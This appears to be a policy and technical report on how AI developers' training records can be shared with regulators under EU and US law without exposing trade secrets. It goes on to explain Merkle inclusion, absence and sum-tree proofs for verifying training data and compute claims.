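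Next, the Commission may ask Alpha to mark its secrets. It can set a deadline for Alpha to justify each claim, supply a version with the secrets blacked out, and describe each redaction without revealing the secret, such as "share of training tokens, by source". If Alpha doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Alpha should therefore redact the manifest before sending it. The case against Beta depends on one entry out of perhaps millions, and that entry would be equally strong evidence with every weight hidden.

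Beta cannot see any of the file until the Commission sends it preliminary findings, which set out the suspected infringement. Beta then has at least 21 days to reply. Under Article 8, Beta itself receives every document that the findings mention, with the secrets redacted. If Alpha has marked its manifest properly, Beta's managers will learn that the broker's bundle contained pirated novels but not how Alpha weighted its sources.

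Beta's outside advisers can see much more. By default, the Commission gives a small number of named lawyers, economists and technical experts unredacted access to every document on its file, including those not mentioned in the preliminary findings. These advisers can't be Beta employees, and they must sign terms of disclosure that forbid them to show the documents to anyone who hasn't signed, including Beta. They may use the documents only for this case and related proceedings under the Act. The Commission can require them to read some or all of the documents on its premises.

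If a technical expert who has read Alpha's manifest takes a job with Beta or another competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, both the expert and the new employer must inform the Commission. The expert must also assure the Commission that they no longer have access to the documents. The regulation doesn't forbid the expert to take the job, and returning the documents is a weak safeguard when the secret is a short list of percentages that a specialist could remember.

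Alpha has only limited chances to object. It can claim secrecy when it marks the manifest. The Commission can reject a claim because it thinks the information isn't secret or because an overriding interest favours disclosure. It must then tell Alpha, which has one week to object. If Alpha objects, the Commission can still disclose the information, but only by a reasoned decision that gives Alpha at least another week's notice. Beta's advisers may also ask the Commission to let Beta see a fuller version, or to admit more advisers. If the Commission finds the request justified, it must ask Alpha to agree, but it can overrule a refusal.

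None of these procedures gives Alpha an express right to object when Beta's first group of advisers receives the unredacted manifest. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document even from these advisers if the harm to Alpha would outweigh the document's importance for Beta's defence. Alpha has a good argument for withholding or redaction, since its mixture weights have no bearing on whether Beta used pirated novels. But the regulation doesn't specify when to make that argument, so Alpha would be wise to include it in the letter that accompanies the manifest.

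### What industry asked for

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, objected that the draft gave third parties too much access to the file and left too many decisions about redaction to the Commission. It also wanted the Commission to treat API access as the normal method of evaluation. Readers can identify some of the later changes from an account of the draft by PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry.

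| Subject | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings (14 days in the draft) | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Time to object when the Commission rejects a secrecy claim (one week in the draft) | Extensions for large or complex sets of documents | One week |
| Logging of the Commission's access | No power to have it switched off | The Commission may have logging disabled, though the draft's words "and remove" are gone |
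| Depth of access to the model | API access first, with deeper access as a last resort | Access up to employee level, if appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Independent experts | A formal right to object, compulsory security checks, and deletion of data | Reasoned observations by the provider, an assessment of the expert's security, and the Act's security and deletion duties |
| Unredacted access to the file | Only for those who need to know | Named outside advisers may read all of it by default |
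| Sharing data in real time | Consultation with the provider on the method | The Commission may invite the provider to suggest a method |

The industry got more procedural rules about the experts and another week to answer findings, but little on the points that matter most for trade secrets. The one-week limit is a problem for a small legal department with a large file. The regulation allows extensions of time limits that the Commission sets, but the regulation itself sets this one, so a company probably can't count on an extension.

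CCIA Europe's objection to unredacted access is weaker. If only the Commission could read a competitor's data in full, the accused company would have to trust the Commission's summary of the evidence against it. Letting outside advisers read the file is a reasonable compromise, and EU competition cases have long used similar arrangements, known as data rooms and confidentiality rings. A stronger objection is that advisers should see unredacted secrets only where those secrets are relevant to the case. The regulation allows this restriction, but as an exception that the Commission must justify.

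The association also asked for a detailed cybersecurity clause modelled on EU data protection law, but the final regulation contains no such clause for the Commission's own systems. The Commission is still bound by Article 78 and by a general 2023 regulation on the cybersecurity of EU institutions. In May 2026, journalists asked what safeguards it was preparing in case officials gained access to frontier models. A spokesperson said only that it would take the necessary precautions, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Three months later, the Commission's AI Office was asking developers how they guard against model theft.

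### When secrecy gets in the way of oversight

These protections also create a risk that developers will label so much material secret that oversight suffers. Officials must spend time on each claim, and a developer with many lawyers can make thousands. Confidentiality also shuts out people with a legitimate interest in what the records show. Only the accused company has a right of access to the file. A novelist who suspects that Beta trained on her book has no such right, even if the Commission holds the manifest that proves it.

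People can request documents from EU institutions under the EU's public-access law, Regulation 1049/2001. The law has exceptions for commercial interests and for investigations, which apply unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In competition cases, the Court of Justice has let the Commission presume that these exceptions cover the whole investigation file, so it need not examine each document. The courts haven't yet decided whether AI Act files get the same treatment, but the Commission has strong reason to argue that they should.

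EU courts settle such conflicts with a proportionality test. They ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive measure would achieve it equally well, and whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit. The outcome depends heavily on what the regulator wants to find out. If the AI Office only wanted to know whether the invented run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, a demand for the full manifest should fail the second part of the test, because chip-hours and utilisation rates would be enough. If it wanted to check that a particular novel was absent from the training data, a list of sources wouldn't be enough, and a search of the full dataset might well be proportionate.

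The courts have also limited how far a company can rely on its own claim of secrecy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment, and she asked how it worked. The Court of Justice held that a company that refuses such a request by citing trade secrets must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The case concerned data protection law, but the same approach would suit the AI Act. The developer may ask the regulator to keep its data mix confidential, but it can't decide alone to withhold it from the regulator.

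Developers may fear lawsuits as much as competitors, but under the third condition in *Bank Austria*, fear of lawsuits may not justify secrecy. The General Court held that a company fined for breaking competition law has no interest worth protecting in hiding the details of its offence, partly because its victims need those details to claim compensation. If courts apply this reasoning to the AI Act, Alpha could keep its mixture weights confidential because rivals would exploit them, but Beta could not hide a finding that it used pirated novels merely because novelists would sue.

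### Remedies for a developer

A developer's best chance to protect a secret is before the Commission discloses it. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must give a company the chance to go to court before handing over documents that the company claims are secret. The week's notice in Article 9 serves this purpose. If the Commission decided to show Alpha's mixture weights to Beta, Alpha could ask the General Court to annul the decision. That wouldn't by itself suspend the disclosure, so Alpha would also have to apply for an urgent order within about a week.

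Neither Article 78 nor the procedural regulation provides for compensation after a leak, so the developer has to rely on general law. Article 340 of the EU Treaty makes the Union liable for damage that its institutions or staff cause in the course of their duties. The developer must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage. It normally has five years to bring the claim.

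Such claims can succeed. In the 1970s Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the Commission documents about his employer's anticompetitive practices. Roche identified him from copies that the Commission had handed over, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for failing to warn Adams after it learned that Roche might prosecute its informant. But the Court awarded him only half of his losses because he had also been careless. The Commission could make a similar argument against a developer that failed to mark its secrets.

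Alpha would probably find causation the hardest part to prove. By the time its mixture weights reached a competitor, Commission officials, outside experts, Beta's advisers and Alpha's own employees might all have seen them. A hacker might also have stolen them from any of these people. If the Commission had obtained access to Alpha's systems and required it to disable logging, Alpha would also lack some of the evidence it needed.

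Damages might also fall short of Alpha's loss. A thousand small trial runs to find good mixture weights would take 1.2×10^23 FLOP, or a little over eight hours on the invented run's 10,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, they would cost about $200,000. Larger trials and staff would add to that, but the greater loss would be Alpha's lead over its competitors, which a court would struggle to value.

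Alpha could also sue a competitor that used the leaked weights. Under national laws that implement the Trade Secrets Directive, a court can order a company to stop using a secret and pay damages if it knew or should have known that the secret came from an unlawful disclosure. This remedy is more useful than a claim against the Commission if the competitor has copied a distinctive file, though it helps much less if an adviser merely remembered that one public collection was worth repeating five times.

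## Redaction rights and public-records exemptions in the United States

In the EU, Alpha gives its manifest to the Commission and then depends on officials to keep its mixture weights from Beta. The main American state laws on advanced AI mostly avoid this dependence by letting the developer redact its trade secrets before anyone outside the company sees the document. The drawback is that the regulator may never learn what the developer removed.

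### What developers publish under California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, the bill doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data. The invented run used 1.2×10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold, so suppose Alpha trains a successor with ten times the compute.

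If Alpha and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, Alpha is a "large" developer with extra duties. It must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning certain risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that gives basic facts such as the intended uses, summarises the risk assessments and their results, and states how much outside evaluators were involved.

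None of these documents is a training record, and SB 53 doesn't require Alpha to put a compute total, a token count or a data mix in any of them. Alpha determines for itself whether the law applies. If it spent 9×10^25 FLOP on pretraining and 1.5×10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.05×10^26 would exceed the law's threshold of 10^26. If Alpha left out the reinforcement learning, it would conclude that it was exempt and publish nothing, and no agency would have the figures to correct it. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

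### Redacting, explaining and keeping the original

Alpha may redact the published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

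Suppose the framework has a page on how Alpha filters dangerous biology out of its training data. Alpha might black out most of the page and add the note "trade secret: design and thresholds of the filter". A reader would learn that a filter exists, but not whether it removes 99% or half of the dangerous material.

No official approves the redactions. The state Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. A document with too much blacked out is arguably a violation, because the penalty clause covers failure to publish a "compliant document". But the clause doesn't list failure to keep the unredacted copy, so a developer that destroyed it might owe no penalty under SB 53 itself. The clause doesn't apply to smaller developers.

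### Confidential filings with the state

SB 53 also requires some private filings. They go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates the response to disasters.

| Document | Who receives it | Can Alpha redact it? | Can the public request it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report | Everyone | Yes | Alpha has already published the redacted version |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from Alpha's internal use of its models, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | No express right, but Alpha writes the summary | No |
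| Report of a critical safety incident, within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No express right, but a "short and plain statement" is enough | No |
| Report by an employee of a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | The Attorney General, among others | No | No |

SB 53 exempts only the last three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can ask a state agency for its records. If the Attorney General's office obtained the unredacted framework, for example, it would have to rely on the Act's general exemptions, such as the one for its investigations, to withhold the document.

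SB 53 protects the internal-use summaries most firmly. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The Office and the Attorney General may send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets first, but the law doesn't require them to ask Alpha or even tell it.

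### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's approach to redaction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers may redact for the same reasons as in California, must explain the redactions where possible, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which represents xAI in its suit against California, describes these requirements in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

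An earlier version of the bill gave the regulator more access. The state Attorney General could have read the unredacted safety protocol, while the public would have seen a redacted one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the final version, developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services instead. The office can make rules to carry out the Act and might try to use that power to demand unredacted copies, but a developer would probably reply that the Act itself permits the redactions. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office and the Attorney General will each enforce some of the duties on large developers.

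A filing without its own exemption would come under New York's Freedom of Information Law, which protects trade secrets, as well as other commercial information from a company if disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to its competitive position. Alpha could easily show such injury for its mixture weights, but would find it harder for a bare compute total because outsiders can estimate it.

### Training records in a federal agency's files

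California may forward an incident report to the federal government. SB 53 also lets developers meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal law or guidance that the Office of Emergency Services has designated as equivalent, even if that involves no report to California. Once a federal agency holds a document, anyone can request it under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone else.

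For decades, when the government required a company to file information, courts generally treated that information as confidential only if its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to obtain. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request to the Department of Agriculture for the amount each store took in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

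This change helps developers most with secrets whose disclosure would do them less demonstrable harm. Under the old test, Alpha would have had to show that a rival could do it substantial harm by learning its compute total. Now it may be enough that Alpha has never published the total and that the agency promised to keep it private. Meta could not make this argument for Llama 3.1 405B because it has published that model's compute total.

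Harm may still matter under a 2016 amendment, which came too late to apply to the newspaper's request. An agency may now withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that Exemption 4 protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests. An agency following that decision would have to explain how releasing Alpha's compute total would hurt Alpha.

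Under FOIA, an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If the requester sues, the agency normally has to list what it withheld and why, and the judge can read the originals in private. SB 53 requires a similar explanation from the developer but doesn't provide for anyone to compare it with the original.

Under the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), a federal officer or employee who discloses trade secrets learned at work without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. A company can't sue under this statute, but the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information, on the ground that the release would break the law. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify the company before releasing the information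 so that it can seek this review.

The criminal ban doesn't bind state officials, and it covers few outside contractors. It applies to a person "being an officer or employee" of the United States, so it's unclear whether it covers former staff. The EU's duty of professional secrecy, by contrast, expressly continues after people leave their posts. FOIA's exemptions also don't authorize an agency to withhold anything from Congress.

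### When disclosure becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the leading case on whether a government takes property when it discloses secrets that a company has filed. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register pesticides for sale. Congress later allowed the EPA to disclose much of this data and to use it when considering competitors' applications.

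The Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protected Monsanto's trade secrets because Missouri law treated them as property. It reasoned that the central right in a trade secret is the right to exclude others, and that disclosure destroys this right. But a regulation can destroy the value of property without being a taking. The decision depended on whether Monsanto, when it filed the data, could reasonably have expected the EPA to keep the data secret under the law then in force.

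| When Monsanto filed the data | What the pesticide law provided | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Applicants could mark their trade secrets, and the EPA could not disclose them | Yes |
| From October 1978 | The EPA could disclose health and safety data | No |

For its filings before 1972, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, but the Court said that a ban on unauthorised disclosure doesn't guarantee that Congress will never authorise it. Monsanto's claim over its filings after 1978 failed because it had knowingly accepted the disclosure terms in return for permission to sell its products, and the terms were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. The government had expressly promised secrecy only between 1972 and 1978. Even for filings from that period, the Court would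 not block disclosure, because a taking is lawful if the government pays for it, so Monsanto had to sue for compensation.

On this reasoning, California would have difficulty opening its existing SB 53 files to the public without compensating developers for any trade secrets in them. Alpha's claim would be strongest for the internal-use summaries, because the law requires developers to submit them confidentially and restricts who can read them. It would be weaker for incident reports, because SB 53 gives developers notice that the state may share them.

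Delayed publication is also possible under *Monsanto*. A new law could require developers to file token counts and cluster sizes in confidence, and could state from the start that the agency will publish them after two years. A developer that filed on those terms could not reasonably expect permanent secrecy, and after two years the figures would have lost most of their competitive value.

A court might not treat offering an AI model to the public as a benefit that a state can grant on conditions. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court largely limited *Monsanto* to sales of hazardous substances, such as pesticides, and refused to treat selling raisins as a special government benefit. A court would have to decide which of these kinds of sale offering an AI model more closely resembles.

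### X.AI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013, which requires public summaries of training data, has no redaction clause. xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day. It then asked the court for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources of the company's datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. The company says it protects this information with confidentiality agreements and restricted access, and that rivals who learned its sources would immediately try to acquire the same data.

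xAI's main argument is that forced publication ends its right to exclude others and is therefore automatically a taking. This argument is important because it would avoid the question of expectations that decided *Monsanto*. If courts accepted it, a legislature could not protect a disclosure law simply by giving developers fair warning. In the alternative, xAI argues that it had no warning. It started developing its data in early 2023, California's legislature first considered the bill in January 2024, and the law covers models released since January 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, agrees that this backward reach could strengthen the claim. xAI adds that AB 2013 provides no compensation.

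Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026, mainly because xAI had described its secrets too generally. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives the fullest account. A company claiming a trade secret has to identify it precisely enough to distinguish it from general industry knowledge. xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, but it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but he objected to xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

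xAI could identify a dataset that it believes no rival has, and explain what the dataset is worth, without giving up the secret in a public complaint, because courts routinely accept such details under seal. The law itself is a harder problem for xAI. xAI argues in its motion that its choice of mixture would be extremely valuable to competitors, which is plausible, but none of the law's twelve categories covers how heavily a developer weights each source.

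xAI came closer with its claim that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Bernal found that AB 2013 requires companies to speak directly to the public and not merely to report to the government. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, direct disclosure of this kind generally has to pass the strictest constitutional test unless it is commercial speech. He thought that the summaries probably were commercial speech, because they help customers choose between products, and so applied a less demanding test. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, which isn't enough for an injunction. Bernal also found it too early to decide whether the law is too vague, and remarked that xAI's own complaint used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout.

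A law requiring developers to file training records privately with an agency would probably be easier to defend under the First Amendment than one requiring them to post the records online.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 17 March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a case page from an advocacy group that supports the state. Nine days later it also filed xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) in the Supreme Court, backing the drug industry's challenge to a disclosure law in Oregon. The Ninth Circuit had upheld that law in 2025. xAI had tried to distinguish the decision in its own motion, arguing that the Oregon law allows a case-by-case judgement about whether the public needs the information.

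The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also questioned the state, asking California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his court until it does, and developers must still publish their summaries.

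### Who can demand the unredacted copy

SB 53's redaction right makes this kind of lawsuit less likely. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" against takings claims, though he concedes they may weaken transparency. They weaken it most where the regulator most needs the detail. If Alpha blacks out a description of a valuable filter, the published page looks the same as if Alpha had blacked out an admission that the filter didn't work. The regulator has to take Alpha's word for what the redacted text contains, whether it needed to be secret, and whether the copy in Alpha's files is unaltered.

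SB 53 doesn't specify who may demand that copy. The Office of Emergency Services receives the private filings, but SB 53 gives it no power to ask for more. The Attorney General can probably get the copy under general law. The heads of California's state departments, including the Attorney General, can subpoena documents when they investigate matters within their jurisdiction. An official who improperly reveals confidential business information obtained through such a subpoena commits a misdemeanour. If the Attorney General has already sued, they can also get the copy through ordinary pre-trial disclosure. In either case, the Attorney General first needs some reason to suspect the redaction.

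An employee could provide such a reason. Under SB 53, developers may not stop staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a suspected violation to the Attorney General. A federal statute also protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who knows that a redacted paragraph describes a broken filter can therefore report it with little legal risk, though doing so might still hurt her career.

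Private plaintiffs can sometimes see more of a developer's training data than the state can. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by authors, a September 2024 court order set terms on which the plaintiffs' lawyers could inspect OpenAI's training data without making it public. The filings that California's Office of Emergency Services receives under SB 53 contain none of that data. Bills on outside auditing, such as California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315, might also give auditors access.

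California could fix part of the problem cheaply by requiring Alpha to file a hash of the unredacted document, combined with a long random number, on the day it publishes the redacted version. The Attorney General could then check whether a copy subpoenaed four years later matched the original. If Alpha instead filed the root of a Merkle tree built from the document's paragraphs, it could reveal one redacted paragraph for verification and keep the rest hidden.

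## Merkle inclusion proofs and what they leak

A Merkle tree lets a developer disclose one record from a log without disclosing the rest. The developer hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. It files the root and keeps the log. Later it can disclose one record with a short list of other hashes, called the inclusion proof. These hashes leak some information about the undisclosed records, and how much depends on how the developer builds the tree.

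### A tree of four records

Real hashes are too long to work by hand, so take a toy hash of two digits. For two numbers a and b, let

H(a, b) = the last two digits of 3a + 7b

Suppose a log has four records, whose own hashes are 17, 42, 88 and 05.

| Node | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1 and 2 | 3×17 + 7×42 = 345 | 45 |
| Records 3 and 4 | 3×88 + 7×05 = 299 | 99 |
| Root | 3×45 + 7×99 = 828 | 28 |

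The developer files the root hash, 28. To prove later that record 3 is in the log, it hands over the record and two hashes: 05, which belongs to record 4, and 45, which covers records 1 and 2. The verifier hashes the record to get 88, combines it with 05 to get 99, combines 45 with 99 to get 28, and accepts the record. If the developer had altered the record so that its hash was 89, the verifier would get 02 and then 49, and reject it. Anyone could cheat in this toy example by writing a different record that also hashes to 88, but doing so isn't feasible with SHA-256.

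### Checking one record in a million

Each extra level doubles the number of records a tree can hold, so 20 levels hold 2^20, or 1,048,576. The invented run has a million steps, so the proof for one line of its step log needs at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Building the tree takes about two million hash operations, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a technical standard for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, sets out the usual way to check a proof. The verifier needs the record, its position i (counting from zero), the number of records n, the proof and the root.

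1. Reject if i is not smaller than n. Otherwise set s to n − 1 and r to the record's hash.
2. Take the next hash p from the proof. If s is already 0, reject, because the proof is too long.
3. If i is odd or equals s, p belongs on the left, so replace r with H(p, r). If i is even in this case, halve i and s until i is odd or zero, rounding down.
4. Otherwise p belongs on the right, so replace r with H(r, p).
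5. Halve i and s, rounding down, and go back to 2 if any hashes remain.
6. Accept if s is 0 and r equals the root.

For record 3 of the toy log, i starts at 2 and s at 3. Since 2 is even and smaller than 3, the hash 05 goes on the right. Both numbers then halve to 1, so 45 goes on the left, and r is 28. The extra halving in item 3 is for logs whose length isn't a power of two.

Mozilla's code for Merkle inclusion proofs adds a 0 byte before each record and a 1 byte before each pair of hashes, then hashes the result. Without these markers, a developer could pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as a record.

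Some designs handle odd numbers more simply, by copying the last hash on a level so that it has a partner. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that keeps records for pricing training data. However, a log of records A, B and C then gets the same root as a log of A, B, C and C, so the root doesn't prove how many records the log had. This is a weakness when the number of training steps is part of the claim.

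### What one proof reveals about the other records

The length of a proof reveals roughly how long the log is. A proof with twenty hashes suggests a log of 524,289 to 1,048,576 records. This inference can be wrong, because a record near the end of a longer log can have a proof of the same length, and several tree sizes can produce the same valid proof, according to the notes to a Rust library on docs.rs. But a rival often won't need to infer the size, since Mozilla's format includes both the size of the tree and the position of the record. The opened line of the step log probably gives the batch size too, and multiplying that by the number of steps gives the run's token count.

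The developer can hide the log's length by padding it with dummy records up to a size that every developer uses, say 2^24 (about 16.8 million). Every proof then has 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, however long the run was. Padding takes very little computing, but the regulator can no longer count the real records from the tree. The developer could give the regulator the true count in confidence, and the regulator could open a few of the supposed dummies to check that they are empty.

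The left and right turns on the way up the tree give a record's position in binary. This hardly matters in a step log, where each line already includes its step number, but it matters more in a data manifest sorted by source. If the regulator opens two files from the same supplier at positions 40,000 and 90,000, it learns that the supplier provided at least 50,001 files. Shuffling the manifest before hashing it prevents this inference. Shuffling a step log is less attractive, because a regulator that asks for step 412,307 then can't tell whether the tree holds a second version of that step elsewhere.

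A more serious leak comes from the hash of the neighbouring record, which is always part of the proof. Suppose the neighbour is the next line of the step log, and its only unknown fields are the learning rate, the batch size and the model's error. If a rival considers 1,000 learning rates, 20 batch sizes and 2,000 error values plausible, it has 40 million combinations to try. At a million hashes per second, it finds the right one within 40 seconds.

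Public documents are even easier to test. Xu and colleagues hash each document in their tree without adding anything random, although they add a random number when they commit to a model's parameters. Anyone who sees a document's hash in a proof can compare it with the hashes of known web pages.

As with a single file that is easy to guess, the solution is for the developer to add a long random number, called a salt, to each record and reveal it only when opening that record. With 32-byte salts, a million records need 32 megabytes of extra storage, and each opening is 32 bytes longer. The main risk is that the developer loses a salt and can no longer open that record.

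An opened record may contain more than the regulator needs, and salting doesn't hide the excess. To disclose less, the developer can give each field its own salt and its own place in the tree. With ten fields per line, the log has ten million entries and a proof needs 24 hashes instead of 20. Alpha could then open the batch size of one step and keep the learning rate on the same line hidden.

### Proving that a document is absent

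To prove that a document is in the training data, the developer builds the tree with one leaf per document and opens the leaf for that document. To prove that a document is absent, the developer needs a tree whose leaves are sorted by hash. If the four toy hashes are sorted as 05, 17, 42 and 88, and a novel hashes to 60, the developer opens 42 and 88 and proves that they are adjacent, in positions 3 and 4. As long as the whole tree is sorted, it can't contain 60.

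The absence proof works only if the tree is sorted. A developer could build an unsorted tree and put 60 at the far end, so somebody has to check the order of the whole tree, or the design has to give each document only one possible place. A sorted tree also leaks information, because a regulator that asks about one novel learns the hashes of two other documents. A few absence proofs are enough to estimate the collection's size, because the gaps between neighbouring hashes narrow as it grows. Salting the hashes would protect the neighbours, but then the verifier couldn't work out where the novel belongs.

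*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by separating a document's position in the tree from its content. The position comes from a verifiable random function, which works like a hash with a secret key. Only the developer can compute the position, which looks random to everyone else, but the developer can prove to anyone that it is correct. Each document has only one position, where the tree stores a salted hash of the document.

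When the regulator asks about a novel, the developer first proves what the novel's position is. If the novel is in the tree, the developer gives an ordinary inclusion proof. If it isn't, the developer shows that the position is empty. Positions are strings of bits, and each fork in the tree is labelled with the starting bits that all positions below it share. Suppose the novel's position starts with 1011, and the fork labelled 10 has two branches below it, labelled 100 and 1010. Neither label matches the start of the novel's position, so the position is empty. The verifier sees the hashes of both branches but can't test them against known documents, because it has neither the key nor the salts. It can still get a rough idea of the number of documents from the depth of the tree.

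The researchers estimated the computing time by timing existing code for Parakeet, a similar registry designed for use in WhatsApp. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proving or checking a single entry took tens of microseconds. If the documents in the invented run averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 10^10 of them, a hundred times as many as in the largest test. At the same rate, the commitment would take under three hours, which is negligible beside a 35-day run. The code would have to be adapted to work from disk, because the researchers couldn't go beyond 100 million entries in memory. The published pseudocode also appears to swap the checks for presence and absence, so anyone implementing the design should be careful with it.

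Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest using such proofs for small training jobs too. A company that fine-tunes an image model on a few hundred pictures could prove that it added no new copyrighted ones, and leave scrutiny of the underlying model to others.

Even if the tree hides its contents well, each answer still reveals whether Alpha used a particular document. A rival that could ask about any document could submit pages from a thousand public websites and find out which of them Alpha had used. The developer therefore needs to limit who can ask and how often.

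### Committing to a compute total

No single record can prove a claim about total compute. In a sum tree, each node has a number as well as a hash. A record's number is the compute it accounts for, and every higher node's number is the sum of the two below it, so the root commits to the total.

Suppose the log of the invented run has four entries, one for each phase of training, with 6, 3, 2 and 1 times 10^24 FLOP. In the same units, the middle nodes hold the sums 9 and 3, and the root holds the run's total of 12, or 1.2×10^25 FLOP. To open the third entry, the developer shows its 2, the neighbour's 1 and the 9 from the other half. The verifier checks the hashes as before and also checks that 2 + 1 = 3 and 9 + 3 = 12. It now knows that the total includes this entry, but it has also learned the exact compute of the fourth phase, which the developer didn't open, and the combined compute of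 the first two.

Every step in the full log uses the same amount of compute, so the subtotals reveal little extra. But many developers change the batch size or text length during a run, and the subtotals would show roughly when and by how much.

Most research on sum trees comes from cryptocurrency exchanges, which use them to prove how much they owe their customers. The exchanges' mistakes are instructive because an exchange may want to understate its debts, just as a developer near a legal threshold may want to understate its compute. Either could do this by adding a negative entry. A record of −3×10^24 FLOP would bring the invented run down to 9×10^24, below the EU's threshold, so the verifier must reject any negative number it sees.

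A subtler trick works against the earliest scheme, which Maxwell proposed in 2014. Falzon, El Khiyaoui and colleagues list it as insecure when presenting their own design. Each node's hash covered the sum of the two numbers below it but not the two numbers separately. For the entries of 6 and 3, a dishonest developer could therefore give the parent the number 6 instead of 9. The developer would claim that the neighbour is 0 when the verifier opens the 6, and that it is 3 when the verifier opens the 3. Both sums come to 6, so both proofs pass. If the developer did this at every level of the full step log, the total would shrink to 1.2×10^19 FLOP, the compute of a single step.

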